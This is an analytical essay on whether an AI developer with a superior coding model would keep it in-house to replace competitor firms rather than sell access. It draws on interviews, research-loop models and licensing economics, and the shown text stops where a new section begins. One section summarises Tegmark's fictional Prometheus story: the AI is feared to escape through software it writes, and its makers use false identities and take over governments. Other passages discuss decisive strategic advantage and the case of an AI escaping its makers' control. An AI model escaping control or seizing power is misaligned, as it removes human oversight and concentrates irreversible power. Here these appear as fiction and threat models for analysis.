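# Would the developer of a very capable AI use it to replace its competitors instead of selling its labour?

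## What does the argument claim?

A company that trains an AI able to write software better than human programmers can make money from it in two ways. It can sell the AI's work, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do now by charging for the use of their models, or it can keep the AI and use it to build products that compete with other companies' products and to build a better AI. Some AI researchers and commentators argue that a company with a good enough AI would keep it, because the company would earn more by using the AI than customers would pay for it. Some also conclude that the company would replace its competitors in one industry after another, and a few argue that it could become more powerful than any government.

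In this debate, a developer is a company that trains its own advanced AI models, and a rival developer is another company that trains comparable ones. A developer sells access when it keeps a model but charges outsiders to use it, usually by the amount of text the model reads and writes. A customer firm is a company in any industry that buys access and that the developer could try to replace, such as a law firm or a maker of accounting software. Compute means the chips and computing time needed to train and run models. Compute is scarce, so using it for customers' requests leaves less for the developer's own research.

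Internal use is a developer's use of a model for its own research, products or business. Some of it is routine. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI had in-house for six months before releasing it, and distinguishes this temporary exclusivity from models that are never released. The argument is about a developer that keeps its best model to itself permanently, or at least for as long as it remains the developer's best.

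### The premises

Set out step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. The developer's AI outperforms human programmers at some commercially important tasks.
2. The developer can direct the AI, so that the AI's work serves the developer's ends.
3. Rival developers have no equal AI for some time. The time they would need to match the developer's present AI is its lead.
4. Using the AI brings the developer more than buyers would pay for access to it.
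5. The developer can get whatever else it needs to turn the AI's work into profit, such as customers, distribution, data, licences and trust. Economists call these complementary assets.
6. Therefore the developer uses the AI and does not sell access to it.

AI developers already come close to satisfying the first premise, and on some tasks they probably satisfy it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, largely because its model Claude writes much of the code. This is the company's own count, and it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Engineers still direct and review the work, so the figure is better evidence that AI makes programmers more productive than that it outperforms them.

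Most of the writing in favour of the argument concerns premise 4. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing AI that companies use only in-house, suggests that the revenue from selling licences "may quickly pale" beside what a company could earn from internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that a developer can give its own AI full access to data and infrastructure that it would never open to a customer. Abramovitch (2026), in *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, gives another reason, using an example from financial trading. If only one trading firm has a better way of reading earnings reports, it collects all the profit from it. Once a second firm has the same method, the two trade against each other, which shrinks the total profit, and they have to split what is left. On this view, the method loses value each time a developer sells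 it to another firm.

A developer could also sell to a single buyer, rather than to everyone or no one. *What working on AI safety taught me about B2B SaaS sales*, an essay from early 2025, explains this option with sports cars. Suppose one buyer would pay $100,000 for a Ferrari and another $70,000, and the first would pay up to $100,000 more to be the only owner. Ferrari earns more by charging that buyer $190,000 for exclusivity than by selling to both for $170,000. Similarly, a software company such as Oracle, whose customers buy software because they cannot write it themselves, might pay a great deal to stop those customers from getting a programming AI. If so, a developer could profit from scarcity without running its own software business, and premise 4 has to hold at the exclusive price as well as the ordinary one. A reader of the essay replied that there are too many AI companies for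 such a deal to cover them all, an objection that also bears on premise 3.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for their own use. Twenty gave a clear answer on whether AI companies would publicly release models that can meaningfully speed up AI research. Half of those 20 expected the companies to keep such models in-house, a fifth expected release, and the rest were somewhere in between. The most common reasons for keeping them in-house were to stay ahead of competitors, which came up in 12 interviews, and the shortage of compute, which came up in 10. Developers' need to earn revenue and keep investors happy also came up in 10 interviews,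 as a pressure towards release. The interviewers had invited 182 people and found some of the 25 through other participants' recommendations, so the interviews are a better guide to how insiders reason than to how many of them agree. The interviews also focused on AI that does AI research, and someone could expect a developer to withhold such AI but doubt that the developer would start competing with, say, accounting software companies.

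### Why programming might be enough

An AI that excels at programming could threaten firms outside the software industry, partly because a great many firms either sell software or depend on it. *More money with less risk*, an essay addressed to anyone with "a uniquely powerful model", suggests building competitors to the products of Adobe, Salesforce and SAP, and to Google's search engine.

The other part is that AI models are themselves products of programming. An AI that programs well might help to build a successor with wider skills, which the developer could then use in fields where the first AI was no help. One researcher at a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that a model very good at coding is "almost already very good" at machine-learning research, and 17 of the 25 interviewees described a progression of that sort. The AI may not need to be better than people at this work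 if it is fast enough. In the fictional opening of the physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, excerpted in Nautilus, an AI starts out slightly worse than its makers at programming AI systems but gets ahead because it works much faster.

The stronger forms of the argument depend mostly on this step from coding to research, which is still a forecast. The researcher who thought the two skills nearly the same allowed that the transition might take some work, and the academics in the sample were more doubtful about explosive growth than the people at AI companies. Writing a program to a clear specification is a different job from deciding which experiment is worth running, and an AI could be superb at the first for some years before it was any good at the second.

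### Three conclusions of different strength

The weakest conclusion people draw is that the developer will compete with some of its customer firms. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, write that developers who build, buy or invest in applications end up competing with the startups that depend on their models. Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, likewise see developers moving aggressively from models into products. This can happen even if most of the argument is false, because a developer with no lead can launch a product and keep selling model access to the customers it competes with.

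A stronger conclusion is that the developer displaces firms across many industries. Butterick, in *Extinction-level capitalism*, expects AI companies to learn which uses of AI make money from the technology customers who pay for access, and then to take over those markets. Replacing workers thus leads to "company-replacement". The anonymous writer catboosted, in *The Last Company*, goes further and imagines developers withholding their best models and entering every industry that relies on knowledge work, with Anthropic running its own hospitals and bank. The essay is speculative, and it measures progress in multiples of the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model without defining that unit. It does show how much the stronger conclusion depends on premise 5, because a developer needs buildings, nurses and licences to displace hospitals, and different resources to displace banks.

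The strongest conclusion is that the developer gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other forms of power large enough to dominate everyone else, including governments. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that domination may require much more than the ability to destroy, perhaps a position that no existing or future attack could overturn. Several states can already devastate their enemies with nuclear weapons, but none dominates the world.

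People who study catastrophic risks from AI count this outcome among them because nobody could undo it. If premise 2 holds and the developer controls its AI, a handful of executives would hold power that no court, electorate or army could take back. If premise 2 fails at a late stage, the AI would hold that power. Field and colleagues found that concentration of power was among the worries their interviewees raised most often. Some of the harm might come much earlier. Butterick thinks democracy would already decay in a country where citizens had lost their bargaining power as workers and relied on a few AI companies for basic needs, even if none of those companies defeated a government.

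Evidence for the weakest conclusion does not establish the strongest. A developer that launches a design tool and takes sales from a customer firm is doing what large software companies have done to their business partners for decades. To gain a decisive strategic advantage, it would also need a lead long enough to matter militarily and politically, control over much besides software, and governments that let it happen. One interviewee at a leading AI company did not expect governments to allow it, and told Field and his co-authors that if a developer tried to keep such a system to itself, "the FBI would raid them".

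### Where the argument comes from

The general idea is older than any AI that could program well. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued over how suddenly AI might improve. In his post of 12 November, Hanson asks the reader to imagine being a venture capitalist who receives an odd business plan. A company called UberTool wants to build tools that help its own staff build better tools. It will sell a few minor patents and keep its main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can "enter and dominate most industries".

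Hanson meant the plan as a test of credulity. The closest real case he knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 using computers to improve the tools of the people who improve computers. In 1968 Engelbart's team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the team dispersed without displacing anybody. Hanson thought this happened because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which mostly accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky attributed the difference to how quickly a competitor's output improves its own ability, which he thought would happen far faster for an AI than it did for Engelbart's engineers. He also said he would distrust an UberTool that talked about return on investment, because people who believed in such a plan would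 not act that way.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed at length whether a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, and suggested that a project run by AI might escape the management problems of large human organisations. Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) includes a story in which, according to Impett's summary in *Prometheus Wired*, the AI earns its company money online and eventually engineers a world state under the company's control. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo argued from historical cases that one project could come to dominate even if AI improved gradually in many places at once. After criticism from the AI researcher Paul Christiano and others, he added a note that the argument contained a big mistake.

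It is unclear who first made the version of the argument about programmers. An early statement is *More money with less risk*, which probably dates from around 2023, judging by its prices for GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model. The essay estimates that a fast programmer at $100 an hour produces working code for about $2 a line, while the model produces a line for about $0.00002, a hundred-thousandth of the price. It concedes that the model's code was less reliable, but argues that the owner of a model without that weakness "would be a fool to sell a cheap build-anything service". It recommends keeping the model private partly for safety, because outsiders could not misuse it and competitors would find it harder to copy. Later writers worry that if a company did this, nobody outside it could check what it was doing.

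By 2026 the argument had become a commercial one. Abramovitch says AI companies need to turn a profit and doubts that they can do so by selling access, since makers of freely available models catch up within 6 to 12 months. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, from July 2026, argues that a developer with a long lead should sell access at a high markup, while one with a narrow lead may do best to withhold the model and build products that competitors cannot yet match. The older worry about world domination depends on a long lead, so evidence that leads are short makes a decisive strategic advantage less likely, but under the commercial argument it gives the developer more reason to stop selling access.

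## How would better programming let a developer replace other firms?

A developer could use better programming to gain an advantage over other firms in two ways. In the product route, its AI writes software that competes with what other firms sell, and the profits pay for entry into the next market. In the research route, the AI works on its own successor, which may be good at much more than programming. The two routes fail for different reasons, but a developer can follow both at once, since profits from products buy compute for research and a better AI writes better products.

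### The product route

The developer starts with a market where customers pay a lot for software that took many programmers years to write, such as payroll software. Its AI writes a rival product, and because the AI's labour costs little, the developer can undercut the incumbent and still make money. Once enough customers have switched, the developer uses the profit to do the same in the next market.

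Better programming would help the developer most in writing the rival product. The developer would still need to know what the product should do. Payroll software, for example, must follow tax rules that differ between countries and keep changing, although anyone who buys the incumbent's product can see most of what it does. Selling and supporting the product depend much less on code. Persuading a company to trust a new supplier with its payroll is a sales job, and when the software gets somebody's wages wrong, someone who understands payroll has to correct the mistake.

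A new market is easier for a developer to enter the more it resembles the last one it entered. A developer that has sold payroll software to 5,000 companies can offer them accounting software too. If it wants to open a bank, it has money and very good programming, but it has to build almost everything else from scratch.

### The research route

The research route needs no customers, at least at first. The developer uses its AI to improve AI software, which here means everything that goes into a model apart from the chips, including algorithms, training methods and data. Better software lets the developer run more copies of the AI on the same chips, or makes each copy a better researcher, and this stronger workforce then looks for the next improvement. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each one tends to take more work than the last.

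Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, uses a toy model to show how these two effects work against each other. One AI does all the research and writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AIs. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, two AIs need three months for the second and four AIs need four and a half months for the third, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If the second doubling instead takes three papers and the third takes four and a half, the AIs need one and a half months and then just over one month, so progress speeds up.

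In general, if each doubling takes *k* times as much research as the one before, it takes *k*/2 times as long, because twice as many AIs are working on it. Progress therefore accelerates if *k* is below 2 and slows down if *k* is above 2. Forethought expresses the same condition with a number *r*, which is how many times the software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. In the accelerating example, the times for all the doublings add up to eight months, so software in the model improves without limit within that time. Real software would reach physical limits before then, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

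Acceleration also makes a small lead matter more. If a rival developer follows the same accelerating path one month behind, it will have completed one doubling when the leader completes its second, so the leader's software will be twice as good. When the leader completes its seventh, just under seven months in, the rival will have completed only four, so the leader's software will be eight times as good even though its lead is still one month. In the slowing example, the leader's software is never more than twice as good, and most of the time the two developers are level. These comparisons assume that both have equal compute and that the rival learns nothing from the leader.

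To estimate *r*, Forethought compares how fast AI software improved in the past with how fast the number of researchers grew. For image recognition, Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, estimated a central value of 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central values for four other kinds of software ran from 0.8, for computer chess, to 3.5. Forethought thinks these figures leave out a lot, including new abilities and the improvements developers make to a model after its main training, so it raises its best guess to between 1 and 4. But researchers also had more and more compute for experiments in those years, which may account for some of the progress. For a developer with a fixed stock of chips, Forethought lowers the guess to between 0.5 and 2, which allows either outcome.

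Training time is another obstacle. If each new model takes months to train, the AI cannot improve itself much faster than that. Forethought expects this to delay the acceleration rather than prevent it, because the developer could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run.

A developer that only wants to get ahead may not need *r* above 1. If the software first doubled in a month and *r* were 0.7, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software would still improve about thirtyfold in under a year. The calculation makes a more demanding assumption about its starting point, which Forethought takes to be an AI that can do every task in AI research, not just the programming. The chips used to train a leading model could probably then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, so such an AI would soon do far more research than the human staff.

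### Is the research loop running already?

AI now does part of the research, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether that part is already large enough for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or compute. Their condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms > 1

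The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the ratio is 1. They estimate the third number at about 6.5 from the past relationship between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one scale. The condition holds if one more point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet the condition, switching from the older model to the newer one would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

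Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on that figure, so they estimate it roughly. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. That works out to a gain of about 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the survey answer is very likely too high. A gain of 15% a point would have made the staff more than nine times as productive.

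The conclusion that the loop does not yet sustain itself depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list, but do not use, an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. That estimate would lower the threshold to about 7% a point, which a gain of 9% would clear. But developers have recently begun to spend much more compute on running AI for their own research. If research effort has therefore grown faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. In a research note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration. They also expect the gain per point to be rising. The loop has probably been too weak to sustain itself so far, but it would not have to become much stronger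 to do so.

It could also start and then stall. AI may speed up only some parts of model building, and the other parts would then limit the overall pace. Some of the parts it does speed up have limited room to improve. If a piece of code already uses the chips at 50% efficiency, it can become at most twice as fast, however many AIs work on it. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) starts from a common observation among researchers that AI agents contribute to frontier research on their own but so far find only the easiest improvements.

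Products bring in revenue, which buys compute and data to improve the model. The better model then brings in more revenue, and Cunningham and colleagues think this is plainly happening at AI companies already. But revenue from selling access to the AI buys the same chips, so this favours making products only if using the AI earns more than selling access to it.

### Tegmark's secret team

Tegmark's story in *Life 3.0* follows both routes, beginning with research. *AGI achieved internally* (Thompson, 2023) reprints most of it with notes. The Omega Team, a group inside an AI company, has made its AI, Prometheus, extraordinarily good at programming AI systems but left it weak at much else. The team starts Prometheus on a Friday morning and lets it redesign itself. By 2 p.m. the fifth version is far ahead on every test the team has, and by nightfall the tenth version is ready to earn money.

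The first market is Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs such as transcribing recordings. Prometheus can do about half of the kinds of job there, and writes a separate small program for each. The team runs these programs on computers rented from Amazon, under thousands of invented names, and earns more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on computing. It doubles its money every eight hours until it is earning about a million dollars a day. Earning more than that would attract attention.

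The team next chooses to make animated films, because people can watch them without running a program that Prometheus wrote. The team estimates that a million dollars of computing could produce a computer game that earns $250 million in a week, but its security specialist objects that a game needs full access to the player's computer, which Prometheus could use to escape. The same worry rules out most other software. Prometheus is bad at making films at first and learns by watching a few hundred. The team buys the advertising and recruits the staff itself, because it does not trust Prometheus with either. Within three months, its streaming site takes in over $100 million a day.

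In the later stages, Prometheus writes research reports for hired scientists and engineers, who do not know where the reports come from. They test the ideas and build better computer hardware, which the team reserves for Prometheus. Lawyers hide the team's ownership of companies that sell batteries, solar panels and cancer drugs. The team then wins the public's trust through news channels and uses its influence to take over the functions of governments.

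| Step in the story | What programming contributes | What else the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus redesigns itself | Most of the work | A large computer cluster and reliable tests of progress |
| Online piecework | A small program for each kind of job | Rented computers and thousands of false identities |
| Animated films | Software for drawing and rendering | Storytelling, a sense of what audiences like, advertising and staff |
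| Computer hardware | Little | New physics and engineering, and people to test and build things |
| Batteries, drugs and robots | Little | Factories, clinical trials, patents and lawyers |
| News and politics | Very little | Journalists, public trust and the favour of politicians |

Only the first two steps are mainly a matter of programming. Piecework suits a narrow AI because the buyer never meets the seller and can check the result at once, but for the same reason it pays little and soon runs out. By the time the team makes films, Prometheus has learned a new trade, and by the time it designs hardware, it surpasses human scientists. Tegmark can include these later steps because he assumes the research route succeeds over a weekend. He also has the team stay out of the ordinary software market, where an AI programmer should do best, because the team cannot be sure of controlling what its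 AI writes.

### Software is one input

Firms with better technology often lose to firms that have the other things needed to sell it. The economist David Teece explained why in a 1986 article that made "complementary assets" a standard term for these things. One of his cases was the British company EMI, which introduced the CT scanner in the early 1970s. Hospitals that bought the complicated machine needed training and servicing, which EMI, unlike General Electric, was badly placed to provide in the United States. EMI left the scanner business within a decade. The main objection to the product route is that a developer with cheap code but no complementary assets would be in EMI's position.

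Recent evidence on programmers supports the objection. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code, as they took up three generations of AI tools between 2022 and 2026: tools that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. It compared each adopter with a similarly active programmer from the same week a year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI today use it privately.

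Programmers who had adopted all three kinds of tool wrote about 17 times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. They made 180% more commits (saved sets of related changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but produced only 30% more releases (finished versions for people to use). According to the researchers, releases rose less because people still have to review the code, fit it together and decide when it is ready.

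They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and the human work that follows. This is low, meaning that more of one input does little to make up for a lack of the other. Suppose that code and later human work matter equally to the finished product, and that the amount of human work stays the same. Twice as much code would then give 21% more finished product, and unlimited code would give 26% more.

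The developer would also have to get people to use its product. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose from mid-2025, but total use of apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps found almost no users. Either the additional apps were poor or people had not discovered them yet, and we cannot tell which from the data. Either problem would make it harder for a developer to displace an incumbent. However, the data exclude software that companies sell to other companies, which is the market the developer would enter in many versions of the product route. Most programmers in the study were also not trying to take over an industry, and a developer with billions to spend could hire reviewers and salespeople.

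Output rose further at a company that pushed hard for it. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized business software firm told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the firm's programmers from January 2024 to April 2026. The firm measured output in pull requests, which are sets of changes that a programmer submits for inclusion in a product. Pull requests per active programmer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. Some of the rise was part of a general upward trend at the firm, and the paper's main estimate is that AI raised each programmer's output by 46%. The typical pull request became larger, so the programmers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes also grew faster than routine maintenance.

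The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the company handled this largely by having AI review them. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that programmers later had to undo did not rise, which is some evidence that quality did not fall, although this measure would miss damage that takes longer to appear. So a company can partly automate at least one of the human stages that delay finished software.

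AI also raised output by 44% in projects the company had started since 2022, compared with a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. This favours a developer that builds a rival product, because it starts with no old code. But the company in the study already had customers and a sales force. He and colleagues also counted pull requests, not releases or revenue, so they cannot say whether the company earned anything from the extra code.

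### If AI did the other work too

Supporters of the argument can reply that the developer will also use AI for any human work that delays finished products, including selling, customer support and management. According to MIT Sloan, Demirer and his co-authors similarly conclude that the gains from the tools they studied depend on whether AI also eases the later stages of production.

The reply may be right, but it requires a much more capable AI than premise 1, which is only about programming. The AI would also have to win over a suspicious buyer, calm an angry customer and decide which products to drop. Assuming it can do all this is close to assuming that AI can do most office work. A developer with such an AI would threaten a great many firms, but its skill at programming would be only a small part of the reason. It is also unclear whether a large firm staffed by AI could coordinate itself.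 Finally, some complementary assets are not work at all. AI could fill in the application for a banking licence overnight, but the regulator still decides when to grant it, and depositors decide whom they trust.

Better programming might lead to the wider skills through AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help find better algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The research loop needs only the narrow ones. An AI could keep getting better at making training more efficient, where ideas can be tested quickly, while hardly improving at selling insurance. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Narrow progress could still produce broader capabilities, for instance if the AI found a way for models to learn a new job from very few examples.

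Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that better programming would let a developer replace other firms. He argues that AI models become good at what they get to practise, and that programming is unusual because programmers have left an enormous record of the work itself. For most jobs there are only descriptions and advice. Models trained on plenty of advice about the board game Dominion, for example, can write well about strategy, but this does not teach them to win. Learning faster would not help where the data do not exist. Reed thinks a developer could not simulate the missing experience either, because it often depends on what customers want, and nobody knows that until someone offers them a product. He admits that part of this is a guess, and his case would be much weaker if an AI could learn a job as quickly as a bright new employee.

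If Reed is right, an AI company might do best to "conquer verticals one by one", running whole businesses in one industry after another. It would enter each industry to give its AI the practice it lacked, and would have to pay for that practice while the AI was still mediocre at the job. Its lead in AI would have to last through years of learning in each industry. Customer firms willing to share their data could teach the AI many of the same things while paying for access.

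## When does using the AI pay more than selling it?

Premise 4 compares what the developer earns by using its AI with what buyers would pay for it. In the simplest case the two amounts are equal. The example below, with made-up numbers, shows why.

A bookkeeping firm charges small shops 100 each for a year's work, which is the most they will pay. The work costs the firm 60 per shop, so it earns 40. A developer's AI would cut the cost to 10. If the developer sells the AI to the firm, the firm's profit per shop rises from 40 to 90, so the firm would pay up to 50 for it. If the developer starts its own bookkeeping service instead, the firm can lower its price to 60 before it loses money, so the developer has to charge slightly less than 60, and its own cost is 10. Either way, the developer earns about 50 per shop, which is the amount its AI saves.

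If the developer sells the AI's labour, the bookkeeping firm keeps the other 40 as its old profit, whereas the shops get that 40 through lower prices if the developer enters the market.

A developer that can credibly threaten to enter the market can collect this 40 as well. The bookkeeping firm expects to earn nothing if it refuses the AI, and 90 before the fee if it is the only firm that has it. It would pay up to 90 for an exclusive licence, which is 40 more than the developer would earn by replacing it. So the ability to replace a firm can make selling to it more profitable. The firm would have to trust the developer not to take the money and then enter anyway, or sell the AI to other bookkeepers. The deal could also be illegal, since competition law generally forbids companies from dividing markets between them.

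### Only one monopoly profit

The example is close to an old argument in competition economics, which *A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2006) traces to Robert Bork and Richard Posner of the Chicago School. Suppose one company controls an input that every firm in some market needs. Customers in that market will only pay so much, so there is a single monopoly profit to collect, and the supplier can collect all of it through the price of the input. It gains nothing by taking over its buyers' business, and may even lose, because the buyers may operate more cheaply than the supplier could or offer customers more variety, and the supplier can charge for those advantages too.

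In the bookkeeping example, the most that anyone can earn from a shop is 90, the price of 100 minus the cost of 10. The developer can already collect all of it by selling an exclusive licence for 90. But the AI is not essential, since the bookkeeping firm can carry on without it at a cost of 60, so the developer gets only 50 when it cannot threaten to enter.

A reader of Abramovitch's essay on AI companies' profits similarly asked why shopping centres let their units to shops instead of running the shops themselves. Abramovitch replied that the owner's advantage is the property, and that the owner can collect most of the profit as rent. An owner who opens a coffee shop in one of the units gives up the rent on it, so the coffee shop has to do better than the best tenant would. Likewise, if a developer is short of compute, an hour of computing spent on its own bookkeeping service has to earn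 more than the best outside customer would pay for that hour.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Entering a market usually costs money. If the developer has to spend 20 per shop on sales staff, licences and other complementary assets, entry earns it 30 instead of 50, and it does better to sell. Its threat to enter is still credible, because entry would be profitable. If entry cost more than 50, the bookkeeping firm would know that the developer would lose money by entering, and would again offer no more than 50.

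Buyers rarely hand over their whole gain. If the bookkeeping firm keeps half of the 50 it saves, the developer gets 25 from selling and 50 from entering, so it enters. Again, a credible threat to enter changes the result, because the two companies can earn 90 together if they agree, 40 more than the developer could earn alone. If they split this extra 40 equally, the developer gets 70, which is more than the 50 it gets from entering.

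A sale may also help the buyer to copy the AI. One method is distillation, in which a company trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. Suppose the bookkeeping firm no longer needs the developer after one year. Over two years, the developer then earns 50 from selling and 100 from entering. Even if it threatens to enter, it can collect only 90 from the firm, because the threat stops working in the second year, when the firm's costs are as low as the developer's. A buyer that planned to copy the AI would be willing to pay extra in advance, but offering to do so would reveal the plan.

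Finally, the developer may have to charge everyone the same price. Suppose a second firm, in a different market, also has costs of 60 and customers who pay 100, but the AI would save it only 20. At a price of 50, only the bookkeeping firm buys, and the developer earns 50. At a price of 20, both firms buy, and it earns 40. If it entered both markets instead, it would earn 50 in the bookkeeping market and 20 in the other, for a total of 70. It could also earn 70 by selling to the bookkeeping firm at 50 and entering only the second market.

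| Assumption | Sell without a threat | Enter | Sell exclusively, with a credible threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| Entry costs 20 | 50 | 30 | 90 |
| Buyer keeps half of what the deal adds | 25 | 50 | 70 |
| Buyer copies the AI after a year (total for two years) | 50 | 100 | 90 |
| One price for two markets (total for both) | 50 | 70 | 120 |

The developer usually does best by threatening to enter the market and then selling, because a sale avoids the price war that entry would start. Anyone who argues that the developer would replace the bookkeeping firm has to explain why the two companies cannot make this deal. The reasons could include copying, mistrust, competition law or a buyer that does not believe the threat.

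Entry also looks better if it drives the bookkeeping firm out of business for good. The developer could then raise its price back to 100 and earn 90 a year from each shop. That would last only until someone else with costs of 60 saw the high price and opened a bookkeeping firm.

### What a new competitor costs the seller

The developer in the example had no bookkeeping product before it made its choice. A company that already sells a product loses some of its profit when it licenses its technology to a competitor. According to Arora and Fosfuri (2003), in *Licensing the market for technology*, the company should still license if the fees, minus the costs of making the deal, exceed the profit it loses to the new competition. The loss comes from rent dissipation, the fall in the total profit from an advantage as more firms gain it.

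A formula named after the nineteenth-century economist Antoine Augustin Cournot shows how large this fall might be. Suppose *n* identical firms each decide how much to produce, production costs nothing, and the price is 1 minus their total output. Each firm then earns 1/(*n*+1)², so together they earn

*n*/(*n*+1)²

One firm earns 0.25, two firms together earn 0.22, and five together earn 0.14. Five firms with the same technology therefore make a little more than half of what one would make alone.

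A sole producer therefore never licenses in this model. If it licenses one competitor and takes all of that competitor's profit as a fee, it earns 0.22 instead of 0.25. The 1999 version of the paper (Arora and Fosfuri) shows that the answer can change if the company already has a competitor. Each of two producers earns 0.111. If one of them licenses a newcomer, each of the three earns 0.0625, but the licensor can also collect the newcomer's profit, for a total of 0.125. The licensor gains because the other producer bears part of the loss from the added competition.

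The licensor gains little from selling a licence, and nothing if the newcomer keeps much of its profit. The licensor must collect at least 78% of that profit to gain when the market has two producers, and at least 36% when it has five. This holds even if the other producers have no technology to sell. If they do, they can offer licences of their own, which puts the licensor under more pressure to sell.

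In Arora and Fosfuri's model, a company licenses less when its licensees' products would be more like its own than other producers' products are, because it then faces most of the new competition itself. Arora and Fosfuri report that licensing is common in petrochemicals and in pulp and paper, where everyone's product is much the same, and limited in pharmaceuticals. In the model, research laboratories that make no products also license more than producers do, because they have no sales to lose.

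Like the laboratory, an AI developer that sells no accounting software has no accounting sales to lose when it sells AI to accounting software companies. If it launches an accounting product, every sale of AI to those companies cuts into its profit from that product. This also explains why Big Technology advises a developer with a long lead to sell its AI models at a high markup, while a sole producer in Arora and Fosfuri's model never licenses. Big Technology is describing a developer that earns its money from AI models, whereas Arora and Fosfuri's producer already serves the whole market and gains no customers by letting in a competitor. A developer that is still planning its accounting product is in between and should count the profit it expects from that product as part of the cost of selling.

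### The difficulty of promising to stop

The claim that there is only one monopoly profit depends on the supplier being able to collect it. Rey and Tirole explain why it often cannot. A patent holder that has sold one licence is tempted to sell another, because the second sale harms the first buyer, who has already paid. Buyers expect this, so they pay less from the start.

The same problem arises when a supplier sells varying amounts to a fixed set of buyers. In the Cournot example, the industry's total profit is highest when total output is 0.5, so a supplier with two buyers would like to sell each of them enough to produce 0.25. But once the first buyer has agreed, the supplier and the second buyer can make more money together if the second buyer secretly takes enough to produce 0.375. The first buyer foresees this and refuses to pay the full price. The buyers end up producing a third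 each, and the supplier collects 0.22 instead of 0.25, even if it takes all their profit. With five buyers it collects 0.14. The Cournot formula therefore also describes what a monopoly supplier earns when it cannot convince each buyer that it will limit its sales to the others.

The supplier can solve the problem by giving one buyer exclusive rights or by using the input itself. This result is the best support for Premise 4, because it means that using the AI can pay more than selling it even if nobody else has a comparable AI and buyers keep none of the profit. In Rey and Tirole's analysis, foreclosure is profitable because it protects a monopoly profit that the supplier would otherwise compete away through its own sales.

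A published price can also make selling more profitable. If the developer charges every customer the same amount per use, it cannot secretly favour one of them. Rey and Tirole point out that laws against charging customers different prices can therefore protect a monopolist's profit, although they are meant to do the opposite. In the Cournot example with five buyers, a published charge of 0.5 per unit would earn the supplier 0.21, about 50% more than private deals would. With only two buyers, it would earn 0.17, less than private deals would. A developer that sells to thousands of companies at list prices therefore has less reason to keep its AI to itself than one that negotiates privately with a few large customers.

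The developer may also both use the AI and sell its labour. Rey and Tirole find that a supplier that competes with its buyers will generally want to sell them a limited amount if they could switch to an inferior substitute. If it refused to sell, they would use the substitute, and the supplier would lose fees they would have been willing to pay.

### Trading on markets

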